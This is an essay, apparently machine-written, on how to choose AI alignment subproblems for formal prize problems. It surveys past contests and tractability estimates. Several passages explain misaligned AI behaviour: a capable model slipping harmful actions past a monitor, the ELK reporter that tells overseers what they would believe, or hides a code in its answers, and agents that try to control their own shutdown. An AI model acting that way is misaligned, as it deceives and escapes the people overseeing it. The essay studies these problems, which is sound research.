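# Choosing which AI alignment subproblems to pose as formal prize problems

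## What a formal prize problem is and what the choice of problem decides

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. No one has a complete solution, and most researchers work on some part of the problem, such as detecting deception by a model or working out how an artificial agent should reason about changes to itself. A formal prize problem is one of these parts, offered with a reward and stated precisely enough that a fixed procedure or a neutral judge can decide whether a submission solves it. The sponsor chooses the problem before anyone starts work and must then award the prize according to the published text. This means the sponsor pays for a submission that meets the text even if they learn nothing from it, and pays nothing for research that helps with alignment but doesn't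 meet the text.

### From a worry to a winning condition

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, published a list of project ideas that included prizes for alignment. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked into such prizes later that year, reports that one of the fund's candidate problems was to make image recognition models near-perfectly robust to adversarial examples with no loss of average performance. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it.

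A sponsor worried about dangerous AI might care about misread pictures because a similar error could let an AI system cause harm. Suppose a company uses one AI model to monitor a second, more capable model and block its harmful actions. If the second model can find a harmful action that the monitor classifies as harmless, the action goes through and no one is alerted. This is a threat model, meaning a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. The sponsor's intent, meaning what it wants to learn or obtain, is a way to train classifiers that no opponent can fool.

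The intent is too loose to pay out on, so the sponsor writes a formal statement, the exact text, mathematical claim or scoring rule that decides submissions. It might run as follows. A classifier f wins if it labels at least 95% of 10,000 secret photographs correctly and if, for at least 94% of them, with x the photograph and y its true label,

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255.

Here δ is a change to the picture, and the limit means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Nobody can try every δ, so each entrant also submits a program that generates a proof of the property for each photograph. The sponsor's software checks the proofs. That software is the adjudicator, meaning the person, panel or program that decides whether a submission meets the formal statement.

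The figures are invented, but the gap between the problem's intent and its formal statement is typical. The problem is meant to cover any opponent, but the statement covers only small changes to pixels, and the monitor in the threat model may not process photographs.

### Prizes, grants and awards

The reward for a formal prize problem is an inducement prize. The sponsor names a result in advance and pays whoever delivers it, regardless of their method or costs. Examples include the eighteenth-century British rewards for a method of finding longitude at sea and the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered money for landing a privately funded robot on the Moon.

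The choice of problem matters so much in an inducement prize because the sponsor gives up most of its freedom to change course before the first entrant starts work. A grant-maker judges a plan and a team, pays for the work in advance, and bears the loss if nothing comes of it, but it can agree on a new direction with its researchers partway through. A recognition award, such as the Fields Medal in mathematics, honours work that already exists, so its committee sees the work before choosing and need not have said beforehand what it was looking for.

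Some sponsors keep their discretion over what wins by running a judged contest, which has no exact winning condition and in which experts pick the entries they think are best. Entrants therefore cannot know what will win. Rethink Priorities objects to theory prizes in alignment on these grounds. It argues that outsiders need a clearer target than "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work", and that without one they may stay away or distrust the verdict.

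### The Millennium Prizes

Most people who propose a large alignment prize have in mind the prizes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, announced in 2000. The institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven open problems and published an official description of each. The problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

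The procedure is slow by design. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in September 2018, does not let solvers submit solutions to the institute. They must publish them instead, normally in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. Other mathematicians then have at least two years to examine the proof, which must win general acceptance in the field. The institute may count journal articles, conferences and awards that deal with the solution as signs of acceptance. It decides only after this whether the case merits a special committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The institute makes its decision after the committee reports, and does not have to explain it to the solver.

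The same rules also cover disproofs, counterexamples and work on related questions. For P versus NP and for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, a proof in either direction qualifies. For the other problems, the institute may pay the full prize for a counterexample that settles the question. If the counterexample exposes only a special case and the problem survives rewording, its author may get a small sum from other funds, and the $1 million stays on offer. A paper on closely related questions that does not address the official description is not eligible. The prizes therefore depend on judgment, even though the problem statements are exact. The institute has sole discretion over what counts as a complete solution, and it has reserved the right to follow its intent where the wording is flawed.

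In a quarter of a century the institute awarded one prize, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman put his proof online in 2002, was awarded the prize in 2010, and declined the money (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, two claims arrived within three months, both made with heavy use of AI.

The first case shows how much the exact wording of a problem matters. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that a system of AI agents had proved that a fluid initially at rest can reach unbounded speed in finite time under a smooth external force. The official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them resolves the problem. A and B assert that the motion stays smooth, while C and D assert that it can break down and allow such a force. OpenAI proved C and D. Hindustan Times' *With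 AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that in November two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, posted a paper claiming the same kind of breakdown with no external force. That result, if it holds, is stronger, because zero is also a smooth force and so an unforced breakdown would satisfy C as well. The difference doesn't matter for the prize, and a sponsor who cared only about the unforced case would have had to say so in the description in 2000.

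Both teams used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean automates much of the adjudicator's work, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that people must still make sure the statement in the code is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. When Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, written with Anthropic's model Claude, two organisations from the Lean community certified both statement and proof within a day, although the code is about 17 million lines long. The institute has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI does not intend to claim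 the Navier–Stokes money.

This became the usual model because any mathematician can read the description and know what would count as a solution, without first persuading a panel that the result matters. The problems were also prestigious before the prize existed, and other mathematicians do most of the checking.

Unlike the Clay Mathematics Institute, a sponsor in alignment must usually write the problem before offering the prize, because the field has no stock of agreed problem statements. The institute says that its list, unlike the one David Hilbert drew up in 1900, was meant "not to define new challenges" but to record difficult questions that mathematicians were already struggling with. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) likewise describes the problems as classical questions and "not arbitrary puzzles".

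### Proposals for an alignment equivalent

Three proposals from 2022 ran into this difficulty. Several smaller alignment contests already existed by then. In February, Holden Karnofsky (2022), then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* what alignment result would justify a $1 billion prize. He meant the sum to illustrate scale. He wanted a fairly concrete result that met at least one of three conditions: it would change many people's minds about how hard alignment is, it would improve the odds that very powerful AI turns out aligned, or pursuing it would make many researchers' work more valuable.

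He thought it would be a serious misfortune to launch a prize of that size and discover soon afterwards that a different problem would have been better, because the prize would compete for attention with everything else in the field and deliberately pull people away from their existing work. He therefore wanted someone to compare the existing research programmes first, and he knew of fewer than ten people who were doing that even part-time. A prize for outsiders needs a problem that addresses the hardest parts of alignment and is open to newcomers who have not absorbed an unusual worldview, but he thought very little alignment research did both.

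In June 2022 a participant in an online forum proposed a more modest version, asking which problems could carry prizes of $1 million to $10 million. The problems should have unambiguous solutions and serve as milestones rather than complete answers, and the prizes should be won quickly so that sponsors could learn and offer more. One reader replied, in earnest, that the prize should go to whoever clearly defines the alignment problem. Another agreed that a definition would be most of the way to a solution.

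The reply is right that an exact definition would be very valuable, but a prize for one would fail by its own standard. To decide whether a proposed definition captures "the alignment problem", an adjudicator would already need to know what a correct definition looks like. A panel could only say which definition it prefers, so the sponsor would be running a judged contest. That may be worth funding, but it comes a stage before a formal prize problem.

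Rethink Priorities studied the question in early autumn 2022 to help its team decide whether to found an organisation that would run a very large alignment prize. The author says he spent about 16 hours on the work and had no other experience with prizes and no close knowledge of technical alignment, and he warns readers to expect mistakes. Feedback later made him slightly more pessimistic, but he did not revise his conclusions to reflect this.

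His proposed safeguard against a bad question consists of three tests, and he would hold back the launch until a question had passed all of them:

- nearly all alignment researchers accept it;
- a survey of the people whom the prize is meant to attract gives generally positive results;
- someone highly sceptical of alignment prize questions has attacked it, and the organisers have edited it in response.

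The first test is the hardest to meet because, by the author's account, alignment researchers did not agree on which questions matter most. He was unsure whether the best of them, in a room together, could come close to agreeing on a list.

The cost estimate starts from the Millennium Prizes. The prize platform Superlinear had put the time spent on P versus NP at 1 million hours. Multiplied by seven problems, that makes 7 million hours over roughly twenty years, or 350,000 a year. The author guessed that an alignment prize, done reasonably well, would attract half of one year's worth, which is 175,000 hours, or one fortieth of the total. He gave a 5% chance to a much better outcome, one quarter of the total. Dividing the prize money by the hours gives the price of an hour of research:

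| Outcome | Hours attracted | Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | Cost per hour, $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling (1/40 of 7 million) | 175,000 | about $5,700 | about $570 |
| Very good (1/4 of 7 million) | 1.75 million | about $570 | about $57 |

The figures in the last column hold only if the smaller prize would draw just as much effort. If it drew 80% as much, the middling figure would rise to about $710. The author estimated that 3.1 million hours of work had gone into AI safety up to that time. The middling outcome would add about 5% to that total, and the very good one about 50%.

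Every step of this estimate is uncertain. It applies one rough guess about one problem to all seven, and the fractions of one fortieth and one quarter are intuition. It also treats the whole prize as spent, whereas a sponsor pays only if somebody wins (though the author notes that an unclaimed prize could damage the reputation of a young field). Most tellingly, the same arithmetic puts the Millennium Prizes themselves at $1 an hour, or $7 million for 7 million hours, and nobody works at that rate for the money. Mathematicians chose these problems for their depth and standing, and would have spent many of those hours on them without any prize. The author became quite unsure whether the Millennium Prizes were a fair baseline after Oliver Zhang, one of the people he consulted, pointed out how much they owe to their prestige among academics.

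His main finding, which does not depend on the arithmetic, was that the project lacked "a Billion Dollar Question or a set of Million Dollar Questions". He called this the main bottleneck and thought money might be available for the right version of the project.

### Four criteria that can conflict

The three tests measure what people think of a question. Four criteria cover most of what a sponsor needs to look for in the question itself. Tractability is the chance that the intended solvers settle the problem within the life of the prize. Stability means that the statement needs no revision during the prize and that small changes to the definitions do not change the answer. Closeness is greater when there are fewer and more plausible linking assumptions, which are the assumptions needed to get from a solved formal problem to a safer real system under a given threat model. Resistance to trivial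 solutions is how hard it is to meet the formal statement without the insight that the sponsor wanted.

Improving a problem on one criterion can make it worse on another, as the image problem shows. Its limit of 8 steps per colour value makes the statement stable, because software can check it and everyone will read it the same way in five years. But the problem is not close, because getting from a winning classifier to a reliable monitor requires assuming that opponents make only tiny changes to pixels and that a method for photographs also works for a model that reads text and code.

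If the sponsor drops the first of these assumptions and allows any change that leaves the picture's content clear to a human viewer, the problem moves closer to the threat model, since real opponents aren't bound by a pixel limit. But "clear to a human viewer" has no mathematical definition, so the sponsor has to appoint a panel, whose verdict may depend on how long it looks at each picture and how many members must agree. Proofs are no longer possible either, because nobody can write down the set of permitted changes. The sponsor instead has to invite people to attack the classifiers and see which ones survive. A classifier could then win the prize because the attackers who took part were weak.

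## When a subproblem is ready for a formal statement

The four criteria apply only to a problem that someone can write down exactly, and much of alignment has not reached that stage. The image problem was easy to write down because researchers already agreed on what a classifier and a photograph are and on what would count as success, and because software could check the result whatever the sponsor thought of the method.

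Suppose a sponsor instead wants an AI system that never asserts anything it believes to be false. Researchers have no accepted definition of belief for a neural network. Until someone supplies one, the sponsor can't state when a system has succeeded, and an adjudicator can only judge whether a submission seems convincing.

Researchers need to agree on how to judge entries as well as on the objects. ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for work submitted before October 2023 on the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme of mathematical research on alignment. Other mathematicians could check any proof in an entry, but the prize was for the "best substantial contribution", and checking proofs does not determine which of two correct theorems is more substantial.

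Most sponsors of alignment prizes have been in a similar or worse position and have run judged contests. Three of these contests, held between 2017 and 2023, show what the judges had to decide by opinion and how entrants reacted.

### The AI Alignment Prize

*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, November 2017) offered $5,000 for new, publicly posted work on aligning AI smarter than humans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and made the final decisions. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. Mowshowitz and Slepnev stated in the rules that the judging would be subjective.

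Readers had trouble working out what to send. One wrote that they couldn't tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted, or whether entering was therefore a good use of their time. Another suggested that the organisers link to varied existing articles that would have made the shortlist. One reader didn't learn that blog posts counted until Slepnev announced the first results under his forum name (cousin_it (2018), in *Announcement*).

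The first round went well enough that the organisers tripled the payout, and three more followed.

| Round | Closing date | Entries | Prizes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 30 June 2018 | from 12 people | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

That makes $60,000 in all. (LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on the forum that hosted the contest, gives $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

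The complaint about who won began with round two, when the top prize went to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counted one of its research fellows and two of its associates among that round's winners. In the comments on the results posted by Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), one person asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should reward a paper that was already under way. One reply, from someone writing as the prize's funder, defended paying for quality. If only work caused by the prize could win, every winner would have to argue that they would have done nothing without it, and nobody could check that.

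The number of entries kept falling. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave entrants more time after round three, then closed the prize after round four (*Announcement*). Several commenters then said they had stopped considering it because the winners were mostly people who would have done the work anyway. One had looked through the awards and found no winner whose full-time project was outside alignment.

The evidence for this complaint is mixed. Scott Garrabrant, who won round one, said his post had sat in his drafts about 20% written for months and he probably would not have finished it without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy thought she would have written her winning essay much later or not at all without it. Alexander Turner developed his entry in his spare time while doing coursework and research on molecule design. Still, the perception alone could keep newcomers away, because in a contest for the best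 work they had to outdo the professionals. One entrant described being discouraged by how polished the winning entries were.

The vague target may not explain the whole decline. Slepnev thought that novelty had drawn people to the early rounds and that the prize offered too little money and prestige. The organisers also allowed only one entry per person in round four, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

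### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that ran a much more focused contest in early 2022. The contest was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer.

ARC explains the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's robot arms and trap doors, which are too complicated for a person to run. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A person watches the predicted video and approves the actions if the diamond is still there at the end. This check fails if a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video still shows the diamond, although the predictor may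 well have represented the theft internally to predict the video correctly.

The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but two different reporters do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

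| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: diamond there? | Human simulator: diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, and people can't label that row correctly because what they see on the screen is misleading. The training labels therefore don't favor the direct translator. If the human simulator is simpler or faster to compute, training may well produce it instead.

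ARC could not define direct translation for an arbitrary neural network, so it had no theorem for entrants to prove and judged proposals by counterexample instead. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that training produces a reporter that gives clearly false answers despite the predictor's knowledge. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning proposal to survive every counterexample that ARC had already published, so that the breaker would need to assume something new. Such a proposal earned $5,000. It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it.

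Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen behind a screen in another, the videos match, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both while a direct translator gives different ones. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward, but they don't track what happened to the diamond. ARC had already listed this kind of failure, so the best such proposals got an honourable mention worth $1,000.

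Another group of proposals would reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI model with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by stripping out differences in phrasing and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers about things the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered a code in the facts a substantial new assumption, but not a code in the wording, and it gave prizes only to proposals it could not break without assuming a code in the facts. Whether a proposal received $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on ARC's judgment of what counts as substantial.

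ARC acknowledged in its results that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. In the comments, an entrant who had received an honourable mention argued that no known counterexample applied to their proposal. A member of ARC responded to a version the entrant had not meant, asked for a precise description, and later realized he had been reading a different submission by the same person. He then sketched a new counterexample, which he said was not yet a formal description either.

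ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, of which $250,000 went to 32 prizes, averaging about $7,800, and the rest to 24 honourable mentions. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* describes a $20,000 award from an early batch. No award in the final results was larger, although ARC had advertised $50,000. ARC did not say why nobody received that amount, but it reported that most submissions followed approaches it had already considered, which ruled them out for the top amount.

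Judging by counterexample is closer to a formal prize than an open call is. Entrants could test their ideas against a public list of counterexamples before submitting, and ARC paid everyone who met the standard rather than ranking them. But whether a proposal survives depends on the ingenuity of the person looking for counterexamples as well as on the proposal itself. The standard could also become stricter during the contest, since any counterexample ARC posted in the comments applied to every later submission.

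### The AI Alignment Awards

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards opened two contests funded by Open Philanthropy, with prizes of up to $100,000. They were aimed mainly at people who had never worked on alignment. One was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI agent stays competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent may learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The other contest was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable agent that lets people turn it off.

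Entrants wrote about 500 words. They could propose a solution, find a new difficulty, or define the shutdown problem more rigorously, so the prize was partly for problem statements. An early version of the rules, which the organisers replaced, gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem, and half for showing an understanding of the problem and explaining the proposal's limitations. Under those rules, an entrant could score highly with a well-explained idea that didn't work.

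The sharpest criticism concerned the judges. A commenter named Jan counted only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among the four judges. He respected them, but thought researchers outside the alignment community would conclude that the community could not find one senior machine learning researcher to take its ideas seriously, despite having hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small circle to look "pretty fishy to established researchers" even if the verdicts were fair. He thought his own contest's more precise rubric and broader panel reduced the problem, though not completely.

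The organisers answered that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these two problems, and that few people had. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, other things being equal. But they thought neither problem had been translated well enough into something a judge could measure or check to allow precise criteria.

Another comment supports them, although its author meant it as a criticism. A researcher who had worked extensively on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, wrote that he considered the technical problem mostly solved, and listed papers that construct corrigible agents mathematically. The organisers treated the problem as wide open. If specialists can disagree about whether the same body of work solves the problem, they don't yet share a success condition, and a more distinguished panel would not supply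 one.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, for a total of $61,000. The judges had to compare mathematical arguments with informal proposals and an experimental paper that used language models to generate 154 test datasets. The top prize went to Elliott Thornley for theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. Any agent that people can reliably shut down must violate one of those conditions, so researchers can consider which to give up. Thornley used this approach to propose a solution.

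Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a smaller result of the same kind. He took two requirements that both sound reasonable for an agent that should pursue some goal without caring whether it gets shut down:

- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- If one action has higher expected utility than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

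Snyder proved that no agent can satisfy both without ending up in a cycle. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the structure of his proof.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because they carry the same chance of shutdown and 9.0 is more than 1.9. It must prefer B to C, because B is better in both columns (1 against 0, and 10 against 9). For the same two reasons it must prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle.

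Anyone can check this without knowing or trusting the judges. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to help in analysing other proposals, since anyone making a proposal must say which requirement it gives up.

### The cost of formalising too early

Snyder's result also shows how a formal prize could have gone wrong. In 2022, a sponsor could have offered $1 million for a method of building agents that meet both requirements and have no circular preferences. The objects are clear, the success condition is exact and a proof is easy to check, but no such method exists. If the rules accepted disproofs, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's do for P versus NP, the sponsor would have paid $1 million for a table with four rows; otherwise, nobody could ever have won the prize.

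A solvable problem that misses the sponsor's intent can do more damage than an impossible one. Someone may quickly show that the impossible problem can't be solved, but people may work on the solvable one for years, and nothing in their progress will reveal the mistake. Karnofsky feared this outcome from a very large prize.

Rethink Priorities warned of the opposite mistake, making a contest depend on a few experts' opinions, which keeps outsiders away. The entry counts only partly support this. ARC and the AI Alignment Awards together drew 315 submissions, and the Awards were aimed at newcomers. But the clearest objections came from people who knew how established machine learning researchers would react, and entry counts don't show how many of those researchers decided not to enter after seeing who was on the panel.

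For a problem that nobody has yet stated well, I would expect a small judged contest to be the cheaper mistake.

The three contests cost roughly $400,000 together, and the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize could change their rules between rounds. The case for a formal statement gets stronger as prizes grow, because a large payment made at a panel's discretion is harder to defend to the people who didn't get it.

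### Paying for the statement first

A sponsor can also pay first for a good formal statement and later for its solution. The first stage would be a judged contest with modest prizes, open to definitions, theorems like Thornley's, and proofs that someone else's proposed statement is impossible or too easy. The sponsor would then choose one statement, finalize its wording, and offer the large prize for solving it.

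The opening stage still depends on the judges' opinions, but the sponsor can give them a firmer basis than whether they like a statement. It could send each draft to several adjudicators with sample submissions, some good and some deliberately flawed, and have each adjudicator decide independently which ones win. If the adjudicators disagree, the draft isn't ready. If they agree on a winner that the sponsor would regret paying for, the draft is precise but specifies the wrong goal.

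None of the three contests had a second stage of this kind, though ARC's later work followed a similar order. After the ELK contest, ARC published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. In 2026, it ran a contest on white-box estimation.

The design creates a conflict of interest, because the person who writes the winning statement has a head start on solving it and may already have a solution. The sponsor can reduce this advantage by publishing the chosen statement some months before accepting solutions, and by requiring entrants in the opening stage to disclose any partial solutions they already have. This is better than barring the winner from the second prize, which would exclude someone unusually well qualified. The sponsor should also announce at the start that it will offer the large prize only if it finds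 a good enough statement. Otherwise it may feel obliged to launch with the best draft it received, even if the adjudicators could not agree on what that draft meant.

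## Tractability: whether the intended solvers can settle the problem in time

Even a problem statement that every adjudicator reads the same way may describe a problem that nobody can solve before the prize expires, or one that somebody was about to solve anyway. Tractability depends on who is trying, for how long and with what resources. Ten graduate students with six months and no computing budget have a different chance of proving a given theorem than an AI company with two years and a data centre. A sponsor who calls a problem tractable should therefore be able to name the solvers, the deadline and the budget.

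Being easy to state does not make a problem tractable, though people often confuse the two. In 1931 Paul Erdős, then 18, asked a question that involves only addition (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). He wanted to know how small the largest of n different whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} meets this condition, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling repeatedly gives a set whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that other sets could improve on this by at most a constant factor, however large n is, and nobody settled the conjecture for 95 years.

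Importance is also separate from tractability. A practical method of the kind P versus NP asks about would break much of modern cryptography, but knowing this doesn't help a sponsor guess whether anyone will settle the question in the next five years.

### What the prize adds

A high chance of a solution doesn't justify a prize by itself, because the sponsor is paying to raise that chance. The quantity to compare across candidate problems is

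gain = (p₁ − p₀) × V,

where p₁ is the chance of a solution during the life of the prize, p₀ is the chance of a solution in the same period if the sponsor offers no reward, and V is what a solution is worth to the sponsor. The table applies this to three invented candidates. Every number is illustrative, including the $1 million reward and the value of $10 million for solving any of them.

| Candidate | p₀ | p₁ | Gain | Expected payout | Gain minus payout |
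|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved | 85% | 95% | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Hard but reachable | 10% | 35% | $2,500,000 | $350,000 | $2,150,000 |
| Out of reach | 0.1% | 0.3% | $20,000 | $3,000 | $17,000 |

The nearly solved problem is the most tractable of the three, but its prize barely pays for itself, because in most of the cases where the sponsor pays out, somebody would have found the solution anyway. The sponsor will almost certainly keep the money offered for the problem that is out of reach, but that prize can still do harm. The table leaves out the entrants' time, and if twenty researchers each lose two months to a hopeless problem, the field loses far more than $17,000.

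The formula is easiest to abuse when candidates also differ in value, as real ones do. If a solution to the out-of-reach problem were worth $2 billion, the gain would be $4 million and the problem would move to the top of the table. That result depends entirely on the prize raising the chance of a solution from 0.1% to 0.3%, a difference nobody can measure. If the prize raised the chance only to 0.11%, the gain would be $200,000.

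The Clay Mathematics Institute's one completed award suggests that p₁ − p₀ can be very small even when somebody solves the problem. Perelman refused the $1 million for the Poincaré conjecture, so he was probably not working for it. Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018) reports that he refused mainly because he disagreed with the organised mathematical community and thought its decisions unjust.

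### Estimating difficulty beforehand

Partial results are the usual evidence that a problem is tractable, and they looked encouraging for Erdős's 1931 conjecture that if all subsets of a set of n positive integers have different sums, its largest member is at least some constant times 2ⁿ. Erdős and Moser had proved a lower bound of a constant times 2ⁿ/√n, and Bohman had found sets whose largest member was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. A sponsor might reasonably have expected someone to close the gap with a proof. In 2026 an AI model showed that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes for some large n, so the conjecture is false and nobody could have won a prize that paid only for a proof.

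Recent progress is probably a better sign that a problem is tractable than a long list of old bounds. Scientific American reported that when OpenAI announced a solution to the soficity problem in group theory, the mathematician Fournier-Facio cited two earlier papers as evidence that humans had not reached a stalemate on it. A sponsor who had followed those papers would have had some warning that a solution might be near.

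Known barriers are a good reason to expect no quick answer. A barrier is a theorem that some family of methods cannot solve the problem, and computer scientists have proved several for P versus NP. A new method may still fall outside every family that the barriers cover. A sponsor should also ask whether a solution exists. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a collection of open problems that involve finding an object with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10–40% of them are unsolvable. Prize rules that accept disproofs remove most of this risk.

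The sponsor can also survey experts. Rethink Priorities wanted a survey of likely entrants before any launch. It also reported that participation in prizes run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. On this view, it might be wise to wait until a well-cited paper has formalised a topic before launching a massive prize on it. But a survey of interest measures how many people will try, and the sponsor also needs to know how many will succeed. It would do better to ask each expert for the probability that the problem will be settled in time, both with the prize and without it.

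The answers may still be poor. In 2025 prediction markets gave an AI system less than a 20% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of the year. In June the mathematician Terence Tao called problems at that level too hard for AI to solve in real time. An OpenAI model then reached a gold-medal score in an internal test under competition conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*, although the markets used slightly stricter criteria.

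A pilot round provides evidence about tractability, but a failed pilot is hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities imagined a $1 million pilot that attracts only weak submissions. The problem might be too hard for outsiders, or the reward too small to interest the right ones. One way to tell is to include control problems whose answers the sponsor already has. The First Proof project does something similar, using problems that its contributors have solved themselves but never published. In its second round, which tested four AI systems, 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. If entrants solve the control problems but fail on the real one, lack of attention is no longer a good explanation.

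### How the estimates have held up

Perelman solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven problems within about three years, and the other six remained open until the autumn of 2026. If each open problem in each year counts as one trial, the record up to that August was one success in about 160 trials. That rate, roughly 0.6% per problem per year, was a very poor guide to the next three months.

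Anthropic gave some warning in August, when it said it had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and had got a potentially new result (Channel Insider, *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, 2026). MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* dates Alpöge's Lean proof to 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

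MathWorld lists each problem's mathematical status separately from the Clay Mathematics Institute's label. On 23 November, it listed the Riemann hypothesis as solved, while the institute listed it as "active". The institute also listed the Navier–Stokes problem as "active", and MathWorld described OpenAI's result on that problem as a proposed solution. The institute has not yet decided on the Riemann prize and cannot award it before late 2028 because it requires a two-year wait after publication.

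Erdős's problems provide a larger sample. He often attached prizes to them, with amounts based on his own view of a problem's importance or difficulty. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems, had 652 unsolved ones on his list in August 2026. Many of those that AI systems had solved by then were obscure questions that had stayed open because mathematicians had forgotten them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Many alignment problems may also be open through neglect, since they are young and have had few serious attempts, so a sponsor can't infer much from the fact that one is still open.

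To get a harder test, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting. He estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre so far. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reported how five models did on the 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, an offline library of papers and no internet access. The model had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean that passed an automatic checker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

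Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, the model solved five.

| Subject of the conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs that are close to two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Erdős's 1931 question | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
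| Trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How many edges a graph can have without containing a smaller one | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | none |

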